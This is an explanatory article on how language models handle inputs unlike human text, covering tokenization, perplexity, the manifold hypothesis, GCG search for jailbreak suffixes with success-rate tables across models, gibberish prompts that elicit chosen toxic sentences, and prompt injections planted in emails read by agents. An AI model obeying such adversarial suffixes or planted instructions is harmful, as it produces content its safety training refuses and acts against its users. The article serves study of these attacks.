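# How language models respond to inputs no human would write

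## What counts as an input that no human would write

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. Developers train these models on enormous collections of ordinary writing, then train them to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. But the network will process any sequence of symbols from its fixed list, whether or not it resembles writing, and a person who runs the model on their own machine can enter numbers directly instead. Researchers have tried gibberish found by automated search, scrambled words, invented scripts and numerical inputs that correspond to no word. Some wanted to break the models' safety training and others to measure how widely it applies, often using similar experiments.

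### From text to next-token probabilities

A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. English tokens mostly match words, while text in other languages splits into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) show a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. The four open models that Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) examined in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* have vocabularies of 32,016 to 50,257 tokens. Newer models' vocabularies can be much larger, such as the 250,624 tokens that the K2 Team (2026) reports in *K2-Horizon* for five of the six open models it released in November 2026.

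The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned during training. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each embedding has 6,144 numbers. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that are close together.

The embeddings pass through many layers of arithmetic, which mix information between positions. At the end the model computes one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

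p(t) = exp(u_t) / Σ_s exp(u_s)

Here u_t is the logit of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin give a simplified example with four candidate words after "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats the calculation.

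A language model uses the text of a prompt only to look up each token's vector in an embedding table. The rest of the model is a continuous function of those vectors, and it returns next-token probabilities for any vectors of the right length. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) makes small changes to a prompt's embeddings to steer the model away from harmful answers without changing the readable text. An attacker can alter the embeddings in the same way.

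### Two stages of training

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook divides training into four stages: pretraining, instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning. This section needs only two groups, pretraining and alignment training. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and supplies most of its knowledge and skill with language. Alignment training, which includes instruction tuning and preference alignment, teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. A typical preference example pairs a question about how to embezzle money with two replies, a refusal marked as better and a set of instructions marked as worse. Training then makes the refusal more likely.

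The two groups differ greatly in size. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and its final round of supervised fine-tuning used about 330 billion, roughly 2 percent as many. That round was mainly for long tasks with software tools, so the part that teaches refusal is presumably smaller still. Its examples are also conversations in ordinary language. Developers do not normally specify what a model should do with gibberish or an invented script, so its behavior there depends on how the training generalizes.

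### How little of the input space text covers

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^20, or about 10^90, different sequences of length 20. Very few of them are readable. Even if a reader would accept a hundred different tokens at every position, which is surely generous, only 10^40 sequences would be readable, or about one in 10^50.

The share that training covers directly is even smaller. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which contains at most 22 trillion different runs of 20 tokens. Their larger vocabulary allows about 10^108 such runs, so pretraining included fewer than one in 10^94. A model must handle text it hasn't trained on to be useful, so this is not a defect in itself. But nearly every possible input is far from anything in training, and we cannot predict from these counts alone how a model will respond to one.

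The set of possible inputs grows further if vectors can be given to the model directly instead of tokens. The open model Llemma 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens and represents each as an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so its tokens correspond to 32,016 points in a 4,096-dimensional space. The model also accepts any other point in that space as input, but no text can produce those points.

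### Perplexity, KL divergence and probes

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

where p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) is the probability that the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Take four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. On average the model's uncertainty was that of an even choice among 2.83 tokens. If the last probability were one in ten thousand instead, the perplexity would be 20.

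Pretraining also minimizes the average inside the formula, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, so low perplexity is a rough sign that a text resembles the training data. Gibberish has high perplexity almost by definition. The measure can apply to a prompt or to an answer. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, use the same average to score how probable a particular reply is after a gibberish prompt, which can make a fluent reply very probable even though the prompt itself is very improbable.

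KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution over outputs, P, differs from another, Q. It is the sum of P(t) log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all outputs t, and it equals zero only when P and Q are identical. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether a strange prompt has the same effect on a model as a readable one.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's internal activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

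### Five kinds of off-manifold input

Researchers often call inputs outside the region of ordinary text "off-manifold". The label covers at least five kinds of input, which require different levels of access to the model.

**Real tokens in an improbable order.** Cherepanova and Zou, for example, used automated search to assemble 20 tokens of word fragments, code symbols and punctuation that made a model produce a chosen sentence. Such an optimized prompt affects the model whether or not a human can read it. Scrambled text also belongs in this category, because shuffling letters breaks words into fragments that seldom follow one another.

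Readable text also counts if it is split into tokens in an unusual way. The word "unhappy" could reach a model as one token, as "un" plus "happy", or as seven single letters, if the vocabulary contains all of these. A standard tokenizer always produces the same split, called the canonical tokenization, and the model has learned from text in that form. Any other split looks the same on a screen but gives the network a different sequence of vectors.

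**Tokens rarely seen in training.** Developers fix the vocabulary before pretraining, and some entries then appear very rarely in the training text. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each token's embedding strayed from its own average position across training checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, the embeddings of rarer tokens strayed further, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. In two EuroBERT models, which train on a different objective, the correlation was weak or absent on average.

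One kind of input that no human would write is text rewritten by an artificial rule. The simplest case is a fixed substitution of one letter for another. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) require the rule to be invertible, so that no information is lost, and simple enough that decoding the text is not itself a puzzle. The model usually has to learn the rule first, from examples in the prompt or from fine-tuning.

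Some inputs contain vectors that match no token. The best-known example is the soft prompt, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. To adapt a model to a task, they trained only a few vectors, which they placed in front of the embedded text, and left the model itself unchanged. These vectors can take any values, not just those of tokens in the vocabulary. For the largest model in their experiments, a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 adjustable numbers.

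| Input | Who can supply it | What a check that reads text receives |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens in an improbable order | Anyone with a text box | The gibberish itself |
| Readable text split unusually | A caller who controls tokenization | Ordinary text |
| Tokens hardly seen in training | Usually anyone with a text box | A string that may look odd or harmless |
| Text rewritten by an artificial rule | Anyone with a text box, if examples in the prompt are enough; otherwise someone able to fine-tune the model | Text that makes sense only to a reader who knows the rule |
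| Vectors that match no token | A holder of the weights | Nothing, or a rough translation into the nearest tokens |

The search that Cherepanova and Zou used to find inputs requires the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but anyone can paste the resulting string into a text box. Vector inputs can't be entered that way. However, many developers publish their models' weights, including K2-Horizon's, and anyone who downloads such a model controls its tokenizer and embeddings as well as its text.

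### How loosely researchers use the word "manifold"

In mathematics, a manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth does to someone standing on it. Bernas and colleagues state the classical version of machine learning's manifold hypothesis, which is that observations with many dimensions concentrate near a smooth surface of far fewer dimensions inside the larger space. If this held for language, "off-manifold" could be defined exactly, as a measurable distance from that surface.

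The strict version fails, at least for token embeddings. Robinson and colleagues tested it by counting how many other tokens lie within a distance r of a given token as r grows. Near a point on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the count should grow like r^k, which is a straight line of slope k on a log-log plot. A significant change of slope within the tested range is evidence against the hypothesis at that token. They found such changes at 68 tokens in GPT-2, 54 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B.

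That is only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so a few clear exceptions are enough to reject the strict hypothesis. Passing the test does not show that a token sits on a smooth surface. The result also depends on an estimate of how sharply the surface may bend, which the researchers set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A very crumpled manifold would fail the test too, but it would be little more useful in practice than no manifold, because distances along it would be unstable.

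The number of dimensions is just as hard to determine. For Llemma 7B, the same study's median estimate is 4,096 at short distances, which is the dimension of the whole space, and 11 at longer distances. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) describes that model's tokens as a patchwork of pieces, each with 14 dimensions or fewer.

Later work makes weaker claims. Bernas and colleagues assume only that small neighborhoods of related meanings lie near one or more smooth surfaces. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, applies the hypothesis to the vectors inside the network, after at least one layer of processing, and estimates that they occupy 1 to 3 percent of the available dimensions in six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But Mabrok's formal statement still places the token embeddings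 on a manifold at the first step, which Robinson and colleagues' tests contradict. In safety research, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term even more loosely in *Manifold of Failure*. They acknowledge that prompts are discrete and speak of a manifold only after mapping each prompt to coordinates, such as scores for how indirect a request is and how much authority it invokes.

The geometry of embeddings concerns single tokens, while "natural-text manifold" refers to whole inputs. Each vector in a gibberish prompt is an ordinary vocabulary embedding, and only the combination is unusual. None of these studies draws a boundary between inputs on the manifold and inputs off it. The phrase is best read as a loose name for the region that ordinary text occupies, which may not be smooth or have a sharp edge.

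### Two questions for the cases

There is some reason to expect alignment training to carry over to inputs unlike the conversations it used. If training has tied refusal to the meaning of a request, the model should refuse harmful requests in any form it can understand. But if refusal depends on the usual wording of harmful requests, the model could still understand a request in an unusual form and carry it out. Cherepanova and Zou found that gibberish steered models into producing harmful sentences at least as easily as harmless ones, and took this as a sign that alignment may not extend to such prompts.

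A low rate of harmful answers does not show that a model is safe on a given kind of input, because a model that cannot understand the input will not answer it harmfully either. In Li and colleagues' experiments, before GPT-4.1 mini learned the artificial script, it gave no harmful answers in it but also scored zero on all three tests of ordinary skill. A fair test has to measure competence and safety on the same kind of input.

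The kind of input also affects whether checks that read text can be trusted. Many safeguards are separate from the model. An input filter accepts or rejects a prompt before the model answers, and a guard model labels prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Gibberish shows up in the text, so a filter can reject it for its high perplexity. An unusual split into tokens is harder to catch, because a filter that receives only the text will tokenize it in the canonical way and score a normal sentence. A vector input may have no text to score, in which case such a check can examine only the model's reply.

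## Gibberish prompts and suffixes found by automated search

The gibberish that researchers study comes from search algorithms that start with arbitrary tokens and keep replacing them until the model is likely to give a chosen reply. These algorithms drew wide attention in 2023 as a way to get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. Researchers later used them to test what else gibberish can make a model write, and whether safety training affects the result.

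### How greedy coordinate gradient search works

The standard algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It requires the model's weights and a target, the text that the model is supposed to write. The search tries to minimize a loss,

L(x) = −Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

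where x is the prompt and y_1, y_2 and so on are the tokens of the target. The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. Nothing in the formula rewards a readable prompt, which is why the results look like noise.

Tokens are discrete, so the search has to improve a prompt by swapping one token for another rather than by making gradual adjustments. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 640,000 possible single swaps, and running the model on every one at every step would take far too long.

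GCG uses gradients to narrow the choice. It represents each token as a list with one entry per vocabulary item, a 1 for the token itself and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. The loss is then a smooth function of the entries, and one backward pass through the network computes how quickly it would change if each entry grew. For a swap from token a to token b at some position, the predicted change in loss is

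ΔL ≈ g_b − g_a

where g_a and g_b are the gradient's entries for the two tokens at that position. If g_a is 1 and g_b is −3, the prediction is that the swap lowers the loss by 4.

These predictions are accurate only for tiny changes, and a swap is a large one. The actual loss may fall by much less than 4, or rise. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps. It runs the model on a random sample of the shortlisted swaps, keeps the one with the lowest actual loss, and starts again from the new prompt.

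GCG may depend less on the gradient than its name suggests. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked an AI agent built on the small open model Qwen3-4B, using both standard GCG and a version that proposed swaps at random. The random version succeeded about 33 percent of the time and standard GCG about 25 percent. At least in that setting, most of the benefit seems to have come from trying many swaps and keeping the best.

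### The 2023 suffixes

Zou and colleagues built GCG to test refusal training. They kept a harmful request in plain English and used GCG to search for a suffix, a short string placed after the request, that would make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to help. A model that begins this way usually goes on to help, so the search doesn't need a complete harmful answer as its target.

The GCG search was run on two open chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, a Llama model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. One suffix, optimized on 25 requests, worked on 98 percent of new requests to Vicuna and 84 percent of new requests to Llama-2. In a separate test, the gibberish was the entire prompt, and the goal was to make the model produce an exact harmful sentence. GCG succeeded for 88 percent of the sentences on Vicuna and 57 percent on Llama-2. AutoPrompt,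 a similar algorithm from 2020 that selects one position before comparing swaps, succeeded for 25 percent on Vicuna and 3 percent on Llama-2.

The suffixes also worked on closed models, whose weights the researchers did not have. They tried several suffixes found using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, on each request and counted it as a success if any of them worked. The suffixes succeeded on 87 percent of requests to GPT-3.5, 66 percent to PaLM-2, 48 percent to Claude 1 and 47 percent to GPT-4, but only 2 percent to Claude 2. Without a suffix, the same requests succeeded at most 8 percent of the time. Having several tries made a large difference on GPT-3.5, where no single short suffix succeeded more than 47 percent of the time.

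Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output. They also found that the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, even as the loss on the source models kept improving. The later swaps probably exploited quirks specific to the source models.

### When a suffix works on other requests and models

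Researchers have since disagreed about how general these suffixes are. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer between them. Models trained on human preferences between replies were very hard to break even when the search ran directly on them, while models trained only on example answers broke easily. This is hard to reconcile with the 84 percent success rate that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-2-Chat, which had preference training. Differences in the search and in what each study counted as success may explain part of the gap.

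*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* makes nearly the opposite claim, that a GCG suffix is "inherently universal and transferable" even when the search used one request and one model. The results in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) help explain both positions, because some suffixes were general but the typical one was not. The paper examined more than 1,000 suffixes, each found for a single request to Google's open model Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2 percent of the other requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

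The largest study of how suffixes transfer between requests is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025). They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried them on the other requests. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5 percent of the variation in success on every model. Some suffixes failed on the request they were generated for but worked on others. For three of the four models, the best predictor of success was how far the suffix moved the model's activations away from a direction associated with refusal.

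Ball and colleagues found that suffixes developed on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two models to break, worked on Qwen 2.5 much more often than suffixes developed on Qwen worked on Llama. This may be because a suffix strong enough to break a resistant model is more than strong enough to break a weaker one. The comparison covered only one pair of small models, so the result may not hold generally.

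### Effects on newer models

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) includes one of the few comparisons across several generations of models that also tests the requests without suffixes. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to six models, with and without GCG suffixes prepared in advance using other models' gradients. They counted a request as successful if at least one of up to 15 attempts worked.

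| Model | Plain request | With GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 83% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

The plain-request column shows that GPT-3.5 answered more than half of the requests without a suffix, given enough tries, so the suffixes explain less of its well-known result than it might seem. GPT-4o answered eight more requests out of 100 with the suffixes than without them. The suffixes did not increase the number that Claude Sonnet 4 answered.

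Attackers can do somewhat better on GPT-4o by trying more suffixes. *SALSA* (2026) reports a 22 percent success rate for AmpleGCG-Plus, a program that generates suffixes, when trying up to 100 suffixes per request. The result depended heavily on which open models the program's training suffixes came from.

Hofer and colleagues tested a different kind of attack on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They placed an instruction, surrounded by gibberish, in material such as an email that an AI agent would read while doing a task for its user. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instruction. They found the strings using Qwen3-4B and selected cases that had worked on that model at least once. These strings succeeded 22 to 36 percent of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate on Gemini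 2.5 Flash was higher, at up to 7.7 percent.

Another Gemini model, 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much worse. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary GCG suffixes found on Llama-2-7B. The suffixes worked on about 45 percent of requests to Flash-Lite, slightly more than on Llama-2 itself, but on only 6 percent of requests to Gemma-7B, a much older and smaller model from the same company. The main comparison doesn't include the requests without suffixes, so Flash-Lite might have answered some of that 45 percent anyway. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that newer models are immune, or that models from one developer respond alike.

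Someone who has a model's weights can run the search on it directly instead of relying on transfer. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with three models in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. GPT-4o judged 63 percent of the replies harmful for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 40 percent for Llama-3.2-1B and 4 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to size. However, the models also come from different developers with different safety training, and the small search budget probably made the largest model look safer than it is.

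They also scored the first two models with a common shortcut that counts any reply without a phrase like "I'm sorry" as a success. This raised the success rate for the Qwen model from 63 to 93 percent. Many older studies used this shortcut, so their success rates are probably too high.

In these tests, suffixes found on small open models had little effect on most of the newer closed models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the clearest exception. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and the tests provide no direct evidence about the stronger models of late 2026.

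### Making a model write a chosen sentence

In the suffix experiments, the model still receives a readable request. Valeria Cherepanova and James Zou instead used only gibberish prompts to make models produce specific sentences. They chose 800 target sentences, 200 from each of four sources: the openings of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, the first sentences of corporate emails, and toxic sentences from AdvBench, a benchmark that Andy Zou and colleagues had created. They tested the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna. Every prompt had 20 tokens, and finding one took about half an hour on a data-center graphics chip.

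A prompt counted as successful if the reply contained the exact target text. The models always output the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would give the same reply.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

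Vicuna was easier to steer than Llama-2 on every source. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna's extensive training for helpfulness also made it more responsive to strange inputs, but they did not test this.

The success rate fell sharply as targets got longer. For targets of up to ten tokens, it was 91 percent on Vicuna-7B and 71 percent on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20 percent and 10 percent, respectively. Some decline is inevitable because one wrong token spoils an exact match. But if each token had the same independent chance of being right, 91 percent at ten tokens would imply about 81 percent at 22, so each token must be harder to get right in longer targets.

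Cherepanova and Zou's explanation is that the gibberish mainly influences the first few words of the reply, after which the model relies more on what it has already written. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 40 to 67 percent on Wikipedia sentences and from 29 to 47 percent on headlines.

The search also succeeded more often for sources whose sentences were, on average, more predictable to the models, although individual sentences showed no clear trend. It succeeded for fewer than 3 percent of targets made of random tokens, partly because of the limitations of the 2023 algorithm. Newer algorithms reach much lower losses on random ten-token strings, according to *Claudini* (2026).

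Cherepanova and Zou also tested a copy of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to remove its knowledge of the Harry Potter books. They searched for prompts that would make it write each of 60 sentences about the books. The fine-tuning made the sentences harder to elicit, but the search still succeeded for 36 percent of them, compared with 66 percent on the original model.

The 36 percent success rate doesn't establish that knowledge survived the fine-tuning. The search starts from the finished sentence, so the prompt it finds could have supplied the content. Some of the target sentences are even false, including the claim that Hermione's cat is white and named Snowy. Comparing success rates on true and false sentences of similar length would have helped separate stored knowledge from steering, but the paper gives only the overall rates.

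### What the prompts contain and how easily they break

On average, only about two of a prompt's 20 tokens also appear in its target, and prompts with more shared tokens were not significantly more successful. This count understates how much of the target's meaning the prompt contains. For example, the prompt for a headline about police in Regina searching for a missing 39-year-old woman contains "thirty", "nin", "woman", "week" and "Regina" among code symbols and fragments, and a person who knew it was a puzzle could guess the subject.

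Other tokens indicate the type of text instead of the topic. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contain "Wikipedia", "ipedia" or "wiki", although these never occur in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". The models were very likely pretrained on both kinds of page. A hint about the source seems to make that source's typical phrasing more probable, which would explain why the search selects these tokens.

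These prompts have about the same perplexity as random tokens. The paper reports 11.73 for the optimized prompts, 11.56 for random ones and 4.10 for natural ones. These figures are logarithms, so the perplexities are roughly 124,000, 105,000 and 60. Guessing evenly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the model predicts the gibberish less well than uniform guessing would.

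The optimized prompts do show some order by another measure. Cherepanova and Zou pooled the prompts and measured how uncertain each token is given the one before it. The optimized prompts scored 13.08, slightly below the 13.35 of random strings but well above the 12.06 of natural text.

The prompts are also fragile. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70 percent of the successful ones, and changing two or more broke over 90 percent. Reordering tokens did slightly less damage, but moving four still broke over 95 percent. Deleting the punctuation, which is common in the Llama-2 prompts, broke 97 percent. Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) also describe such prompts as fragile in *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*.

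Suffixes can work on models they were never optimized for because they only have to tip a model from refusing a readable request to answering it, and many different replies count as success. A gibberish prompt has to determine every word of a sentence, so a small disturbance is enough to make it fail.

### Whether the results show a lack of alignment

Toxic sentences had the highest success rate on all four models, but the raw rates are weak evidence for Cherepanova and Zou's suggestion that alignment may not extend to gibberish. The toxic sentences average 16 tokens, and the paper does not compare them with harmless sentences of the same length or predictability. Many of the toxic sentences are generic insults and threats, while a Wikipedia opening usually includes a rare name, which a model can easily get wrong.

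The exact-match rule also exaggerates the difference. One failed prompt made Vicuna-7B name the right Russian album and call it the band's second and final one, but credit it to a different band. The paper's appendix reports a second measure that also counts replies very close in meaning to the target as successes. On that measure, Vicuna-7B's success rates are 80 percent for Wikipedia and 83 percent for toxic sentences, while Vicuna-13B's are 84 and 80 percent. Llama-2 still has a gap of about ten points.

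Comparing losses provides better evidence. Cherepanova and Zou computed each target's average loss per token after the gibberish prompt and after a plain instruction to repeat the sentence. Averaging per token removes most of the effect of length, and using the same sentences under both prompts controls for some other differences between the sentences. A lower loss means the model is more likely to write the target.

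| Model | Plain prompt, Wikipedia | Plain prompt, toxic | Gibberish, Wikipedia | Gibberish, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.57 | 2.19 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

With the plain prompt, all four models are less likely to write the toxic sentences than the Wikipedia ones, as one would expect after safety training. The order reverses in every model with the gibberish prompts found by search. For Llama-2-7B, the typical probability per token with the plain prompt is 8 percent for toxic text (a loss of 2.5) and 15 percent for Wikipedia text (a loss of 1.9). With gibberish, it rises to 62 percent for toxic text and 55 percent for Wikipedia text.

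Gibberish beats the plain prompt outright on Llama-2, but this is less significant because the plain prompt was probably a weak baseline. A chat model often opens with a remark before it repeats anything, which makes the first words of the target improbable. On Vicuna, the plain prompt usually won. The same effect occurs with harmless text. Using the small model SmolLM-360M, Gabrielli and colleagues found gibberish that made continuations more likely than the original text did. In one case, the loss for a phrase about the division of the British Army fell from 11.2 to 7.2.

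The reversal does not establish that the models generally lack alignment. GCG keeps lowering the loss until it runs out of steps, so the final loss can be low even if the search had to overcome some initial resistance. Running the same searches on the models before alignment training would help to settle this, but Cherepanova and Zou did not include that comparison. If toxic sentences had the same advantage there, alignment training would appear to make no difference under gibberish prompts. Their description also leaves it somewhat unclear whether the gibberish averages cover all prompts or only successful ones. Averaging only the successful ones would make the gibberish look better than it is.

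Writing a harmful sentence is different from complying with a harmful request. A person must already have the sentence to run the search, so the model provides nothing new. Help with a dangerous task would have to contain information the person lacks. A model can also reply agreeably without helping. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that a GCG suffix made two Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, comply, but on unrelated topics such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their average harmfulness scores on the training requests stayed below 0.05, compared with 0.29 for Llama-3.1-8B.

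The 2023 suffix experiments did measure compliance and are the stronger evidence that gibberish can defeat refusal training. But their harmful requests were in plain English. Neither type of experiment tested whether a model would refuse a harmful request written in gibberish.

Random tokens are about as improbable as the optimized prompts, but Cherepanova and Zou report that the models typically respond to them by saying that the question does not make sense. Some optimized prompts that failed had a similar result. Llama-2-7B described one as a cryptic message and offered an interpretation, and it treated another as code for placing an image in an email. Hofer and colleagues also found that random characters around a planted instruction were significantly less effective than optimized ones. An input can therefore be very unlike ordinary text without causing harmful behavior, so the search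 has to find the particular strings that do cause it. In Llama-2-7B, these strings also produce different activations from random tokens.

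## How gibberish prompts are processed inside the model

One way to study how a model processes gibberish is to compare a gibberish prompt with a readable prompt that has almost the same effect. Any differences in the model's activations then can't simply reflect different replies. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for finding such pairs. They call the gibberish prompt the "evil twin" of the readable one.

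### Searching for an evil twin

The method treats a prompt as a probability distribution over replies. For a natural prompt p* and a candidate twin p, the distance between them is the KL divergence

KL(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

where E is the average over replies d that the model gives to p*. Melamed and colleagues estimated this average from 100 sampled replies. The first term doesn't depend on the candidate, so the search only has to find the prompt that makes the sampled replies most likely. This is the loss that GCG minimizes in attacks, with 100 ordinary replies in place of one chosen target.

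One natural prompt for Vicuna-7B was "Name two ways to aerate soil." Its twin, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", had a KL divergence of 3.7, measured over whole replies. This means a typical reply is about 40 times less likely after the twin than after the original, which is a small difference per token if the reply is 100 tokens long. For comparison, GPT-4 was shown the sampled replies and asked for a prompt that could have produced them. It suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which scored 19.4. A typical reply is more than 200 million times less likely after that prompt than after the original.

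The twin is partly intelligible, since it contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". The search worked best when it started from GPT-4's suggestion, which probably explains "aerate soil", but "ways" does not appear in that suggestion. When it started there, the search found a closer match than GPT-4's prompt in 92 percent of 100 cases, compared with 54 percent when it started from arbitrary tokens.

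Surviving keywords may also help explain why the twins worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to several models and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the original prompt. The top rating went to 75 percent of replies from Gemini Pro, 62 percent from GPT-4 and 36 percent from Claude 3 Haiku.

As in the attacks, the loss has no term that favors readable prompts. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) added a term for the prompt's own probability and replaced the greedy search with random sampling. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, this produced much more readable prompts, which made the desired answer only slightly less likely than the original human questions did. Effective prompts therefore don't have to be gibberish, but a search that doesn't select for readability will usually find gibberish, because far more effective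 prompts are unreadable than readable.

### Which tokens have the most influence

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used evil twins to study what happens inside the network. They searched for twins of up to 1,200 natural prompts on each of 17 open models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories, with a tokenizer that keeps words whole, so that its twins would contain words instead of fragments. They kept only twins with a KL divergence of 10 or less, which left between 532 and 1,156 for each open model. The findings therefore describe the cases in which the search worked, which were fewer than half on one model.

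To measure how much each token matters, they removed it and computed how far the distribution of replies moved. The influence score of token i is

s_i = KL(p ‖ p without token i)

One natural prompt for the story model was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its gibberish counterpart was a 19-word string that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "waved glanced dancers."

| Prompt | Highest score | Second | Third |
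|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | final period, 14.80 | "Tom", 7.65 | "played", 2.13 |
| Gibberish | final period, 16.23 | "Bee", 2.75 | "dancers", 0.74 |

In both kinds of prompt, one token usually had far more influence than the rest, and that token was more often punctuation than any other part of speech. Nouns were the largest group at most other ranks of influence.

The final period probably has so much influence because the sampled replies all begin a new sentence. Without the period, the most likely token after "in the grass" is the period itself, so those replies become very unlikely. A high score for final punctuation is therefore weak evidence about how the model extracts meaning from the rest of the prompt.

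In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the last token. They searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as a natural prompt, and kept 208 successful ones. Removing the last token almost always changed the continuation. Most pairs of adjacent tokens within the gibberish never occurred in the training data, but the pair formed by its last token and the first token of the continuation was about as common there as pairs in natural text. For example, one gibberish prompt ends in "they", and the continuation begins "attack the body's own tissues".

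The other tokens also matter, but to different degrees. Only about a fifth could be removed without changing the continuation, which fits the fragility of Cherepanova and Zou's prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer substitutes that left the continuation unchanged, and these were often related in meaning to the original, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Others had hundreds of unrelated substitutes and seemed to act as filler. Token order also mattered, because shuffling the tokens before the last one still ruined the continuation.

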